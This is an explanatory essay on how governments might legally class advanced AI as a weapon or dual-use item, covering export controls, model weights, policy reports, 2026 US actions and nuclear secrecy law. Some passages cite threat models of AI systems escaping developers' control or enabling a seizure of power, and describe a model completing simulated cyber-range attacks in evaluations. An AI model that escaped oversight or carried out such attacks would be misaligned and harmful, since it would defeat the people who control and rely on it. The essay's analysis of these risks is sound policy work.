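# Whether advanced AI could be classed as a terrorist or dual-use weapon, and how governments would treat people who work on it

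## How governments class a technology as dangerous

Governments restrict some technologies because of the harm people could do with them. Uranium enrichment, nerve agents, dangerous pathogens and strong encryption have all come under special rules at some point, and some officials, researchers and legislators now argue that the most capable AI systems should too. They variously describe AI as a weapon, as dual-use (meaning that it has both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses), or in terms of weapons of mass destruction or terrorism. The legal consequences of these labels can range from a company filing paperwork before it ships a product to a person going to prison for life.

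US law matters most here because many of the companies that build frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) are American.

### Securitisation

Before a government uses any legal tool, someone usually persuades others that the ordinary rules are not enough. Political scientists call this political step securitisation. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, and Baele and Thomson summarise its parts in *Securitization Theory*. A "securitising actor" makes a "securitising move" by declaring that an issue threatens the survival of something. The 1998 book lists political leaders, bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups as possible actors. The thing supposedly at risk, called the "referent object", might be the state, its citizens or civilisation as a whole. The move succeeds only if an audience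 accepts both the description of the threat and the remedy. The actor can then take extraordinary measures that would have been hard to justify in normal politics.

Wæver borrowed the underlying idea from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some sentences do things instead of describing them, like "I do" at a wedding. On this view, a minister who calls something a security problem is claiming a special right to deal with it.

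France's response to the Paris attacks of November 2015 shows the whole sequence. According to E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook introduction, President Hollande declared France at war and called the destruction of the Islamic State group a necessity for the international community. He also announced border controls and a state of emergency, which gave the security forces controversial domestic powers. Nobody in this literature claims the attacks were imaginary, and *Securitisation Theory* makes this explicit. Saying that someone is securitising AI therefore doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous.

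The founders of the theory disliked securitisation and preferred "desecuritisation", which means returning an issue to ordinary bargaining. According to Baele and Thomson, though, Roe thinks earlier scholars exaggerated the harm, and Floyd has tried to list the conditions under which a securitisation would be morally right. They also describe Elbe's work on HIV/AIDS, which is probably the closest parallel to the AI debate. Treating an epidemic as a security threat can raise awareness and bring in funding, but it can also move the response away from civil society and towards military and intelligence bodies that have the power to override patients' civil liberties.

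There are at least two competing security arguments about AI. In one, the danger is the technology itself, and the remedy is to restrict the people who build it. In the other, the danger is that a rival country gets there first, and the remedy may be to leave the builders alone. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 paper, finds the second argument throughout the large AI companies' responses to the US government's request for comments on its AI Action Plan. Amazon, for example, wrote that economic and national security interests were best served by "technological dynamism and open markets". The paper objects that this kind of argument turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into a yes-or-no question of national survival. Since security arguments can lead to either remedy, an AI engineer can't tell from them alone whether to expect a licence requirement or a subsidy.

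The public is also a weak check on claims that a technology is dangerous. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most mental work), argues that claims about abstract threats meet little resistance because the public has no direct experience to judge them against. Security agencies can shape the story further by classifying information and deciding who takes part in strategic programmes. Their claims are hard to reject when the evidence is secret. However, the paper also says that if AI systems advance towards decisive military advantages, the technical facts will increasingly support treating AI as a security threat.

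The 1998 version has another gap. The theory began with speeches, but much security policy is made without them. An official who adds an item to a control list has little audience beyond compliance lawyers. Baele and Thomson recount how later scholars turned to practices such as databases, border fences and specialist institutions. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the US, the EU and China, makes a similar criticism about AI. It argues that securitisation theory explains well enough why AI reached the security agenda, but much less about how governments turn the threat into working procedures. Explaining that requires looking at the legal tools.

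### Four things a state can control

A state that wants to contain a technology can go after the object, the information, the person or the organisation.

Governments usually control the object through licences. The main example is export control, which requires a company to get permission before it sends certain goods, software or know-how abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system for most items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items* sets out the ten categories on the EAR's control list, which run from nuclear items to propulsion systems and include separate categories for electronics and computers. Whether a listed item needs a licence depends largely on where it is going, who will use it and what for. Engineers at the exporting company can generally keep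 building the product, and the company can keep selling it at home, while the foreign order waits. The department can also require a single company to get a licence for specified exports by sending it an "is-informed letter", without writing a general rule. The June 2026 order to Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, concerned export controls.

Governments control sensitive information through secrecy classification. In the United States, an authorized official marks a document Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to how much its disclosure could damage national security. Employees with access may not publish the contents or discuss them with colleagues who lack permission, and doing so can be a crime. They often have to work in special rooms on separate computers. Classification normally applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a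 private company's research doesn't become classified just because it could be dangerous. The main exception is Restricted Data, nuclear information that US law treats as secret from its creation, whoever creates it.

If a journalist or independent researcher never signed a secrecy agreement, the government may still ask a court for a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before publication. American courts are very reluctant to grant one. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justification. The argument for such orders is that dangerous instructions can't be withdrawn once they are published, while critics object that the public can't judge whether the censor was right because it never sees what was removed.

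Governments screen people through security clearances and vetting. A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see classified information, made after investigators review the person's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. A cleared person still needs a work-related reason to see a given document. Vetting is a looser term for background checks, which employers can also run on staff who never handle classified information. Losing a clearance can end a person's career even if no one alleges a crime, and the person has little chance of overturning the decision. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a clearance denial.

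Governments can act against an organisation by designating it, which means an official puts its name on a list. Designation also affects everyone who deals with the organisation, and how severely depends on the list. If the US Secretary of State designates a group as a foreign terrorist organisation, anyone who knowingly gives it money, training or expert help commits the offence of material support. If the Commerce Department puts a foreign firm on its Entity List, suppliers need a licence to send it US items. A defence ministry can also label a supplier a security risk and stop buying from it. The supplier's employees have broken no law, but they may lose customers.

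### Deemed exports: one engineer in one laboratory

These controls overlap in practice. The best example is the rule on "deemed exports", which is written as a control on technology but also restricts people in their daily work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* defines a deemed export as the sharing or release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States.

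If an engineer from China is on a work visa at a US laboratory that develops infrared cameras, and a colleague talks her through the design specifications, the law treats the colleague as having sent the technology to China, even though nothing has left the building. New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* uses a similar example. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a US national laboratory, explains that letting someone read plans, talking to them or giving them hands-on training can all count as releasing technology. If sending the technology to China requires a licence, the laboratory has to apply for one before showing it to her, or else keep her out of the meeting and off the shared drive.

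If she gets a green card, the restriction no longer applies, even though her skills and relatives are the same. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the rule covers all foreign nationals except permanent residents, people granted US citizenship and protected persons such as refugees. The bureau treats citizenship of other countries just as mechanically. In one of its examples, an Indian national who becomes a UK citizen counts as British even if he keeps his Indian citizenship. The bureau looks into family, professional, financial and employment ties only when someone's status is uncertain.

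A state that checks only shipments of goods leaves a gap in its security, because people can also pass on know-how through training. But citizenship is a crude measure of risk, since it flags loyal newcomers and misses citizens who sell secrets. Using it also puts employers in a difficult position. One question in the FAQs is written from the viewpoint of an employer who sees that a licence application requires an employee's citizenship and country of origin, but who understands that equal-employment rules forbid asking for them.

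The rule has major limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security places publicly available technology and software outside the EAR, and according to Stony Brook University's staff guidance, *Deemed Exports*, most university research involves no deemed exports.

### Why model weights fit badly

AI is hard to fit into this scheme, mostly because of model weights. Weights are the numbers, often many billions, that a model learns in training. Anyone with the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can refuse a request or cut off a customer. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the file. The developer can't recall those copies, and users can retrain them to remove the refusals it built in.

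A file of model weights is hard to class as either an object or a piece of information. It does work, like a machine, and is very easy to copy, like a document. Yet nobody can learn how to do something by reading it, as an engineer can with a blueprint. The categories in the deemed-export rule were written with other things in mind. The rule, as the Bureau of Industry and Security words it, covers "technology" and source code but not object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Programmers don't write weights the way they write source code, and weights aren't an ordinary compiled program either. A government that wants to control weights should name them in its rules or be ready to argue about which category they fall into.

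If the exemption for published material extends to weights, a company could need a licence to share a closely guarded model with one foreign colleague, but none to post it for the whole world. A state could close that gap by forbidding the posting. Because the ban would stop publication in advance, the state would have to answer the prior-restraint objection if a court agreed that publishing a file of numbers is speech. Cryptographers made a similar argument about source code in the 1990s.

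### Weapon, weapon of mass destruction, dual-use item, terrorist

These labels sound like points on one scale of badness. They come from different bodies of law and attach to different things.

In US export law, "weapon" mostly means an item on the Munitions List, which the State Department administers under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that under these rules, a release to a foreign person counts as an export to every country where that person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency. The Commerce Department's dual-use rules count only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency. An Indian-born engineer with a UK passport would therefore be British under the Commerce rules, but both Indian and British under the arms rules. If the government moved an AI technology from the Commerce list to the Munitions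 List, he might lose access to his own project without having done anything.

"Weapon of mass destruction" is also a term in U.S. criminal law. The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* lists four kinds: destructive devices, toxic chemical weapons, weapons involving biological agents or toxins, and weapons designed to release dangerous radiation. "Destructive device" includes ordinary bombs and grenades, so prosecutors could charge the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction even though the weapon was a pressure cooker bomb. The definition doesn't mention software. Someone who released a nerve agent designed with an AI model's help would fall under it because of the nerve agent, and the model would be evidence. They would face up to life in prison, or the death penalty if anyone died.

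"Terrorist" describes conduct and groups. Under the U.S. Code, a federal crime of terrorism is an offence from a fixed list, committed to sway a government by intimidation or coercion, or to retaliate against it. The list includes some computer crimes, so software can be the means. But the label applies to the person who carried out the act, and the Code has no category for a "terrorist technology".

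"Dual-use item" is the mildest of the four categories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines it as an item with "civil applications as well as terrorism and military" applications, or ones related to weapons of mass destruction. This definition causes a good deal of confusion because the category also includes a great deal of ordinary industrial equipment. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) also cover purely civilian items and some exclusively military ones that don't warrant control under the arms rules, so being "subject to the EAR" is very little indication of how dangerous an item is.

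Public debate often confuses the different ways a government can control a technology. When a politician says that AI should be treated like a nuclear weapon, listeners may picture export licences for the weights, secrecy for the research, clearances for the staff or prison for the founders, and the politician may not have decided which. When a government puts an AI product under export control because of its possible terrorist uses, it has so far only required the makers to apply for a licence, though a reader could easily conclude that it regards them as suspects.

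## The argument for treating advanced AI as a weapon, and the replies

People who want governments to treat advanced AI as a weapon usually worry that terrorists or hostile states might use a model to make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid, and that developers might lose control of the system they are building. An export licence reduces the first danger somewhat but does almost nothing about the second, which is partly why many proposals go much further than export control.

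### The Gladstone report

In March 2024 the company Gladstone AI published *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a report that the US State Department had paid for. According to TIME, the company had four people, ran AI briefings for government employees and wrote the report under a $250,000 contract. *Defense in Depth* warned of "WMD-like" and "WMD-enabling" catastrophic risks (WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction). A WMD-enabling model would help somebody make a weapon such as a nerve agent. "WMD-like" is vaguer, and seems to cover systems that could do comparable damage themselves, including ones that have escaped their developers' control.

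The paper blamed competition for much of the problem. It said frontier laboratories acknowledged the dangers in public but kept funding capabilities at the expense of safety and security, so someone might steal a model and use it against the United States.

Harris and colleagues wanted the executive branch to begin with interim safeguards and export controls on the AI supply chain. Congress would then create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to license development and deployment. Congress would also establish criminal and civil liability, which could settle who is culpable for accidents and weaponisation "across all levels of the AI supply chain". According to TIME, the report said the authorities should "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with jail as a possible penalty. The report also proposed limiting the computing power developers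 could use to train models. Its example threshold, according to The Decoder's *Ban on open source AI models*, was slightly more than GPT-4 required, and today's leading models were trained with far more.

The ban on publishing weights would be a large change for people who work in AI, because several companies routinely publish weights as part of their business. If publication were the offence, an employee who uploaded the file could go to prison even if nobody misused the model. The Decoder reports that the two Harrises, who run Gladstone, expected the recommended ban to be unpopular.

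The report had no legal force. A notice on its title page says that its views aren't those of the State Department or the US government, and the authors concede that some recommendations may be flawed and need expert vetting. Press coverage didn't always keep these qualifications. Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, ran *Government Commissioned Report* with a full headline stating that AI was creating "New Categories of Weapons of Mass Destruction". By dropping the word "like", the headline turned a comparison with weapons of mass destruction into a claim that AI was creating weapons in that category, which is defined in criminal law.

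The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications and technology, came to a different conclusion about open weights that summer. It found too little evidence of "marginal risks" to justify restrictions. Marginal risk means the harm that open weights add to what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and closed models. The agency left open the possibility of restrictions later, and warned that a ban would make it harder to collect the evidence needed to judge whether a ban was justified. It preferred monitoring, which NTIA's *Policy approaches* defends as a way to give the government time to build up staff and knowledge. Monitoring is reasonable if the danger grows slowly enough for officials to notice, but Harris and colleagues thought AI moved so fast that ordinary policymaking would be out of date before it took effect.

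### The comparison with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, gives the fullest version of the analogy. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI companies. By superintelligence they mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They prefer to compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which can also be both useful and massively destructive, because they think comparisons with electricity or the printing press leave out the gravest implications for national security.

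Their strategy treats rival states and terrorists differently. It relies on rival states holding each other back by threatening sabotage. If one country seemed close to dominating the world through AI, another could corrupt its training runs or, in the worst case, attack its data centres. Terrorists are less predictable, so the strategy is to keep dangerous AI out of their hands, as governments have done with fissile material.

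The paper proposes three measures. "Compute security" means treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. A seller would apply for a licence naming the chips and the recipient, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed at their recorded locations. "Information security" means guarding weights and research ideas as governments guard weapon designs. "AI security" covers safeguards such as refusals and customer identity checks on the finished product. The paper compares these safeguards with the screening that DNA synthesis companies do to catch orders for known pathogens.

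Information security measures would affect laboratory staff the most. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that a researcher who goes back to a rival country for a visit could be kept there until she tells officials about her company's research. They also worry that employees might release weights because they believe in unrestricted access to technology or think AI systems themselves should be free. The simplest remedy is closing the blinds during internal presentations, but others are much more intrusive. Governments would help companies vet applicants, and legislators could revise the anti-discrimination constraints that now limit background checks. Companies and security agencies would also share information about "fired AI developer employees who were determined to present high security risks". An engineer identified this way might never work in the field again, and the proposal includes no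 procedure for her to see the accusation or appeal.

*Superintelligence Strategy* criticises proposals for a secret Manhattan Project in a desert compound, partly because a rival could see it by satellite and attack it. The paper also opposes a mass removal of Chinese nationals, who it says make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies, because the talent would go abroad. It would settle for security good enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders, and accepts that a superpower's spies may get through.

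They also disagree with Gladstone about licensing. They argue that best practice changes every year and that most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would rather presume developers partly responsible when someone uses a model to cause serious harm. A company could then release a product without asking permission, but would have a strong financial reason to watch its staff and customers.

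The sabotage part of the strategy could also put an engineer under surveillance by two governments at once. The paper suggests that states collect information on the professional activities of rival developers' scientists, and it predicts that saboteurs will work through insiders, including some who are being extorted.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of deep learning, makes a broader case for government control in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (2024). He lists four threats: attacks by adversaries, damage to democratic processes, a seizure of power by whoever controls the first superintelligence, and loss of human control. He cites a survey of nearly 3,000 published machine-learning researchers in which between 37.8% and 51.4%, apparently depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as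 human extinction. These figures measure worry in the field rather than the probability of extinction, but Bengio argues that even a small chance justifies caution.

Bengio wants governments to have "substantial visibility and control" over frontier work, possibly by moving it under "a secured governmental umbrella". Staff there would presumably need clearances. But he also warns that a leader could use superintelligence to stage a coup from inside the state, and that a race to beat foreign adversaries could increase the risk of both a coup and losing control of the AI. He therefore asks for new checks and balances, laboratories under multilateral governance, and treaties. The lawyer Demetrius Floudas has also proposed an international control treaty, and Gladstone's plan included an International AI Agency to verify compliance with such a treaty.

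### How far the analogy holds

Controls on nuclear material work partly because very few places can enrich uranium. Similarly, few companies can make advanced AI chips. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. If terrorists can't get the chips, they almost certainly can't train a frontier model.

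They may not need to train one, though. Gladstone framed its plan around "breakout timelines", the time an actor would need to train a model from scratch that equals the best available. Its example was a regime that kept this time at 18 months for a GPT-4 equivalent. In July 2024, less than five months after the report's date, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, whose largest version was roughly as capable as GPT-4. Anyone with the hardware to run it could then download it instead of training an equivalent.

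The comparison with uranium is weakest on copying, because a company that leaks a model still has it, unlike a country that gives away enriched uranium. Model weights are more like a weapon recipe, as Hendrycks and colleagues themselves suggest when they note that nobody can take back a bioweapon "cookbook" once it has been published. This is a good reason to try very hard to prevent the first leak, but also a reason to doubt any policy that depends on no capable laboratory in any country ever leaking a model.

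AI also has much wider civilian use than nuclear materials. Hospitals and power stations use nuclear materials, but ordinary people use AI for everyday tasks such as writing emails. Even the dangerous abilities of AI models have everyday uses, because people who defend computer systems look for the same flaws as attackers. When the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked it to stop. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) quotes their letter, in which they called the company's Mythos models "quite good" at finding and weaponising software flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Some signatories came from companies with a commercial interest in AI, such as Nvidia, but their argument doesn't depend on that interest. If attackers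 can use other models, a ban on one of the best mostly hurts defenders.

What an attacker needs besides an AI model depends on the kind of attack. Most of the difficulty of making a simple nuclear bomb is getting enriched uranium. Someone who learns from a model how to grow a virus still needs a laboratory, supplies and manual skill, and a state can control at least some of those. For a cyberattack, a capable model and an internet connection may be enough.

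The split between the inputs also applies to detection. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites would easily find an undeclared data centre, but satellites cannot find a file of weights on a hard drive. Bengio wrote in 2024 that there was no reliable way to verify compliance with an AI treaty, though he hoped that monitoring mechanisms built into the hardware could eventually provide one.

Weapons-style control is therefore fairly well suited to chips and large training sites but poorly suited to model weights. A government that wanted to control weights anyway would have to do it largely by controlling people, especially employees who can access the weights, through measures such as background checks.

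### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the weapon comparison is wrong. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, because hospitals, firms and public agencies take a long time to reorganise around any new tool, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

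Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation controls will eventually fail, because the knowledge and computing power needed to build capable models will spread. Until then, the controls will concentrate AI in a few companies. In their view, a society that had relied on those companies would be badly prepared when somebody else got the technology. They favour resilience instead, meaning defences that work whichever model the attacker uses. Their example is phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the user is a marketer or a thief, but a spam filter at the receiving end can stop the message.

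In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the writer Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputed the claim about slow adoption. They pointed out that professionals such as doctors and lawyers had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve.

Resilience also works better against some threats than others. A browser company can fix a flaw overnight, but a water utility with twenty-year-old control equipment may need months, and there is no quick way to protect eight billion people from a new virus. Narayanan and Kapoor are convincing about phishing and much less so about pandemics. Their view is easiest to defend if current models give attackers only modest help, and there is now some evidence on how much they help.

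### Evidence from biology and cyber tests

In biology, the best evidence is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In it, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Some had access to AI models from mid-2025, while the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core workflow, the trial's main measure, compared with nearly 7% of the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

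This result is evidence against the claim that a chatbot turns an amateur into a bioweaponeer, at least for models of that generation. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025. And the trial doesn't show how much AI would help a trained microbiologist, who is arguably the more worrying user.

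The cyber results suggest the opposite. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, uses "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In May the institute reported that a newer version had also completed a second range, a simulated attack on industrial control equipment. The ranges had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Both conditions make an attack much easier, so these results don't show that the model could take over a well-defended company.

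The Next Web (2026) reports that Mythos also found thousands of zero-day flaws (ones the software's makers didn't know about) outside the ranges, in major operating systems and browsers, including a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classed its GPT-6 Astra model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its own safety framework. The level roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The label has no legal effect. Two days later OpenAI began releasing the model to customers, while restricting its strongest cyber abilities. Since it is selling the model, the company plainly doesn't regard it as comparable to a nerve agent. But it does accept that some users should get less of the model than others, which is the idea behind export licences.

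The evidence for comparing advanced AI to a weapon is currently stronger in cybersecurity than in biology. This complicates arguments that use the term "weapon of mass destruction", which in US law covers biological weapons but not software.

### Senator Warner's remark

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this account to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. The claim went much further than anything published tests had shown.

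The remark was second-hand. The Senate Banking Committee's page for the hearing, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses from a trade association, two think tanks and the research institute AI Now, but none from the NSA or Anthropic. Finley (2026), who wrote the Associated Press story, later found an unnamed US official who confirmed part of the remark. The official said Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly secure government systems, and that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. But this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

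By then the quotation had spread online as a confirmed breach of the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in *The Economist*, wrote that it would be a mistake to take the words literally. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and he regretted leaving out the caveats. Virtual Uncle's newsletter article *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America* suggests that the testers used replicas of the classified networks, but this is the writer's inference.

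It is reasonable to believe that Mythos quickly found flaws in secure systems during an authorised test, but Warner's sentence does not prove that an AI model can defeat classified networks.

The longer version of the quotation in Virtual Uncle also shows that Warner wasn't calling for arms control. He was glad that Anthropic had built the model first, and wanted mandatory testing because the next company might be less ethical.

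### The "Super Intelligence Force"

The US government has since made AI more prominent in its security institutions. In early June President Trump signed an executive order that set up national-security vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation was voluntary, but within two weeks the administration used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. In August Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained about the results. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), published by Warner's office, criticises the administration's "opaque standards" for judging national-security risk. If developers don't know the standards, they can't tell beforehand whether the government will consider their model a danger.

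In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of AI policy across the government as head of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* notes that David Sacks, the previous "AI czar", was a venture capitalist. Clayton is a corporate lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, he also handled terrorism and espionage cases as US Attorney for the Southern District of New York. His deputies include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, but also the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office.

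Under securitisation theory, the appointment is a sign that AI has become a security matter, but it doesn't show which threat the government has in mind. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high," which is the argument about losing to a rival. Trump has opposed strict regulation for the same reason. The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its subjects include civil liberties and overregulation as well as cybersecurity, according to *The Task Force Is Real* (The White Rabbit Report, 2026), a newsletter that relies on POLITICO's copy of the charter.

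The term "Super Intelligence" is misleading. The White Rabbit Report quotes an executive order of 29 September that tells federal agencies to use it in place of "Artificial Intelligence" but keeps Congress's existing definition of AI, which is broad enough to include software that recommends films. Under the order, an official who speaks of the dangers of "super intelligence" may mean a system far beyond human ability or ordinary software of this kind.

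The Justice Department followed on 5 November with its own Super Intelligence Task Force, whose members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the founding memorandum, which targets misuse by foreign states, transnational criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. The task force will recommend enforcement priorities and write guidance on prosecutions, and it can ask prosecutors to notify it before they seek charges in AI cases. The memorandum also directs it to support "SI innovation without burdensome regulation". For now, the department wants to protect the work of engineers at American AI companies, unless prosecutors believe an engineer is misusing it.

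## Nuclear research: information secret from its creation

The US Atomic Energy Act restricts information as well as nuclear materials, and it restricts information more than any other American statute does. People who compare AI to nuclear weapons usually think of uranium and inspectors, but if Congress wanted to keep AI research secret, it would probably start from the Act's rules on information.

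Scientists kept some nuclear research secret before the law required it. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Columbia University, began asking colleagues to hold back papers on nuclear fission so that Nazi Germany couldn't use them. One withheld paper indicated that graphite would work very well in a reactor. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. This is good evidence that withholding a single result can matter. But the arrangement was voluntary, and the field was small enough for one committee to review the papers.

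### What the Atomic Energy Acts cover

Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946. An early draft would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. According to Quist, the drafters found it hard to separate the two, so the final Act controlled nearly everything. The 1954 Act that replaced it is still in force and is hardly narrower. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines the controlled category as all information concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Information is excluded only if the government has declassified it or formally removed it from the category.

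Because this information is secret without any official having to decide that it is, people call it "born classified" or "born secret". On this reading, a physicist who works out a bomb component at home from library books has created a government secret. Quist points out that the Act doesn't forbid her to create it, but she cannot legally pass it to anyone unauthorised. If she has no clearance, she might not be allowed to keep it.

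Under the 1946 Act, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran the nuclear programme, could release information only if publication would not harm the country's security. Almost any useful fact might fail that test. In 1954 Congress wanted private companies to build reactors, so it relaxed the test to allow publication that posed no "undue risk" to security. The U.S. Code's *Control of Information* subchapter also requires the government to review continuously what it can release. The Energy Department, which inherited the commission's powers over secrecy, makes most of these decisions alone. Ityields sole control only for information about the military use of weapons, which it reviews jointly with the Defense Department, and the President settles disagreements. Neither the courts nor the person who produced the information has a role in this procedure.

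Private researchers have one safeguard in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Can information generated by private entities*, which allows only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary to classify privately generated information, and only in writing. The department must then publish a notice, though the notice needn't reveal any details. This rule fits awkwardly with the born-secret theory. Quist argues that the Act itself makes nuclear information secret and that officials can only release it. A researcher therefore can't safely assume she is free to publish just because the Secretary hasn't classified her work.

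Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* section, anyone who passes on Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can be imprisoned for life, and until 1969 could be sentenced to death. If the person merely had "reason to believe" that somebody would use the data that way, the maximum is ten years in prison. A journalist with no clearance and no foreign contacts could fall under this second offence. Under the *Disclosure of Restricted Data* section, current and former employees of the government, its contractors and its licensees also commit an offence just by telling an unauthorised person, and can be fined up to $12,500. The *Injunction proceedings* section lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop someone who "is about to" violate the Act, so the government can act before publication.

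Private parties have usually complied when officials asked them to withhold information or stop research. In 1950 the commission asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies gave up their research on uranium centrifuges at the commission's request. Quist counts only one case in which the government sued a private party that refused.

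### *United States v. The Progressive*

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-leaning monthly magazine in Wisconsin, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland for an article about nuclear secrecy. Morland, who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses, spent six months reading, visiting weapons plants and museums, and interviewing Energy Department officials, and produced a description of how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland (2005) describes himself as a nuclear weapons abolitionist. His managing editor thought the mystique around the bomb mainly kept the public from debating it.

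The fullest account is *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), by four physicists who reviewed a draft of the article and later helped the defence. They found that the draft contained serious technical errors and gave none of the sizes, proportions or precise shapes that a builder would need. A country starting from the article would still have to spend billions of dollars. One of the four nevertheless worried that removing the mystique might prompt somebody to try to build a weapon. George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, had a similar worry and urged the editors not to print the article. When they refused, he gave the draft to the Energy Department.

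The editors then sent the department their final version and asked it to check the facts. The department answered that the article contained Restricted Data. On 8 March 1979 the government asked a federal court to stop publication, and the next day Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order. The lawyer James Goodale (1979) explained in *'Born Classified'* that the government didn't have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information. It only had to show that the article met the statutory definition and that the publisher had the knowledge the Act requires.

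The judge first tried to get the magazine to censor itself, according to the press report *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*. When that failed, he granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. His opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), distinguished the case from the Supreme Court's Pentagon Papers ruling. Warren reasoned that those papers were historical, that the government had given no convincing reason why they would harm national security, and that no statute had authorised an injunction against them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act authorised one against the article. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb faster. He also saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

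Warren then reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would damage free speech, whereas wrongly letting it publish might contribute to a nuclear war, after which nobody would have any rights left.

This comparison favours the censor almost regardless of how likely the war is. A judge who used it in a case about superintelligence would nearly always rule for the government too. The ruling also depends on whose estimate of the danger the judge accepts. Morland, in *The 1979 Bethe*, notes that Warren cited an affidavit from Bethe, the physicist whose own article the government had cut in 1950. Ray Kidder, who designed nuclear weapons at the Livermore laboratory, sided with the magazine, and Warren had little means of telling which of them was right.

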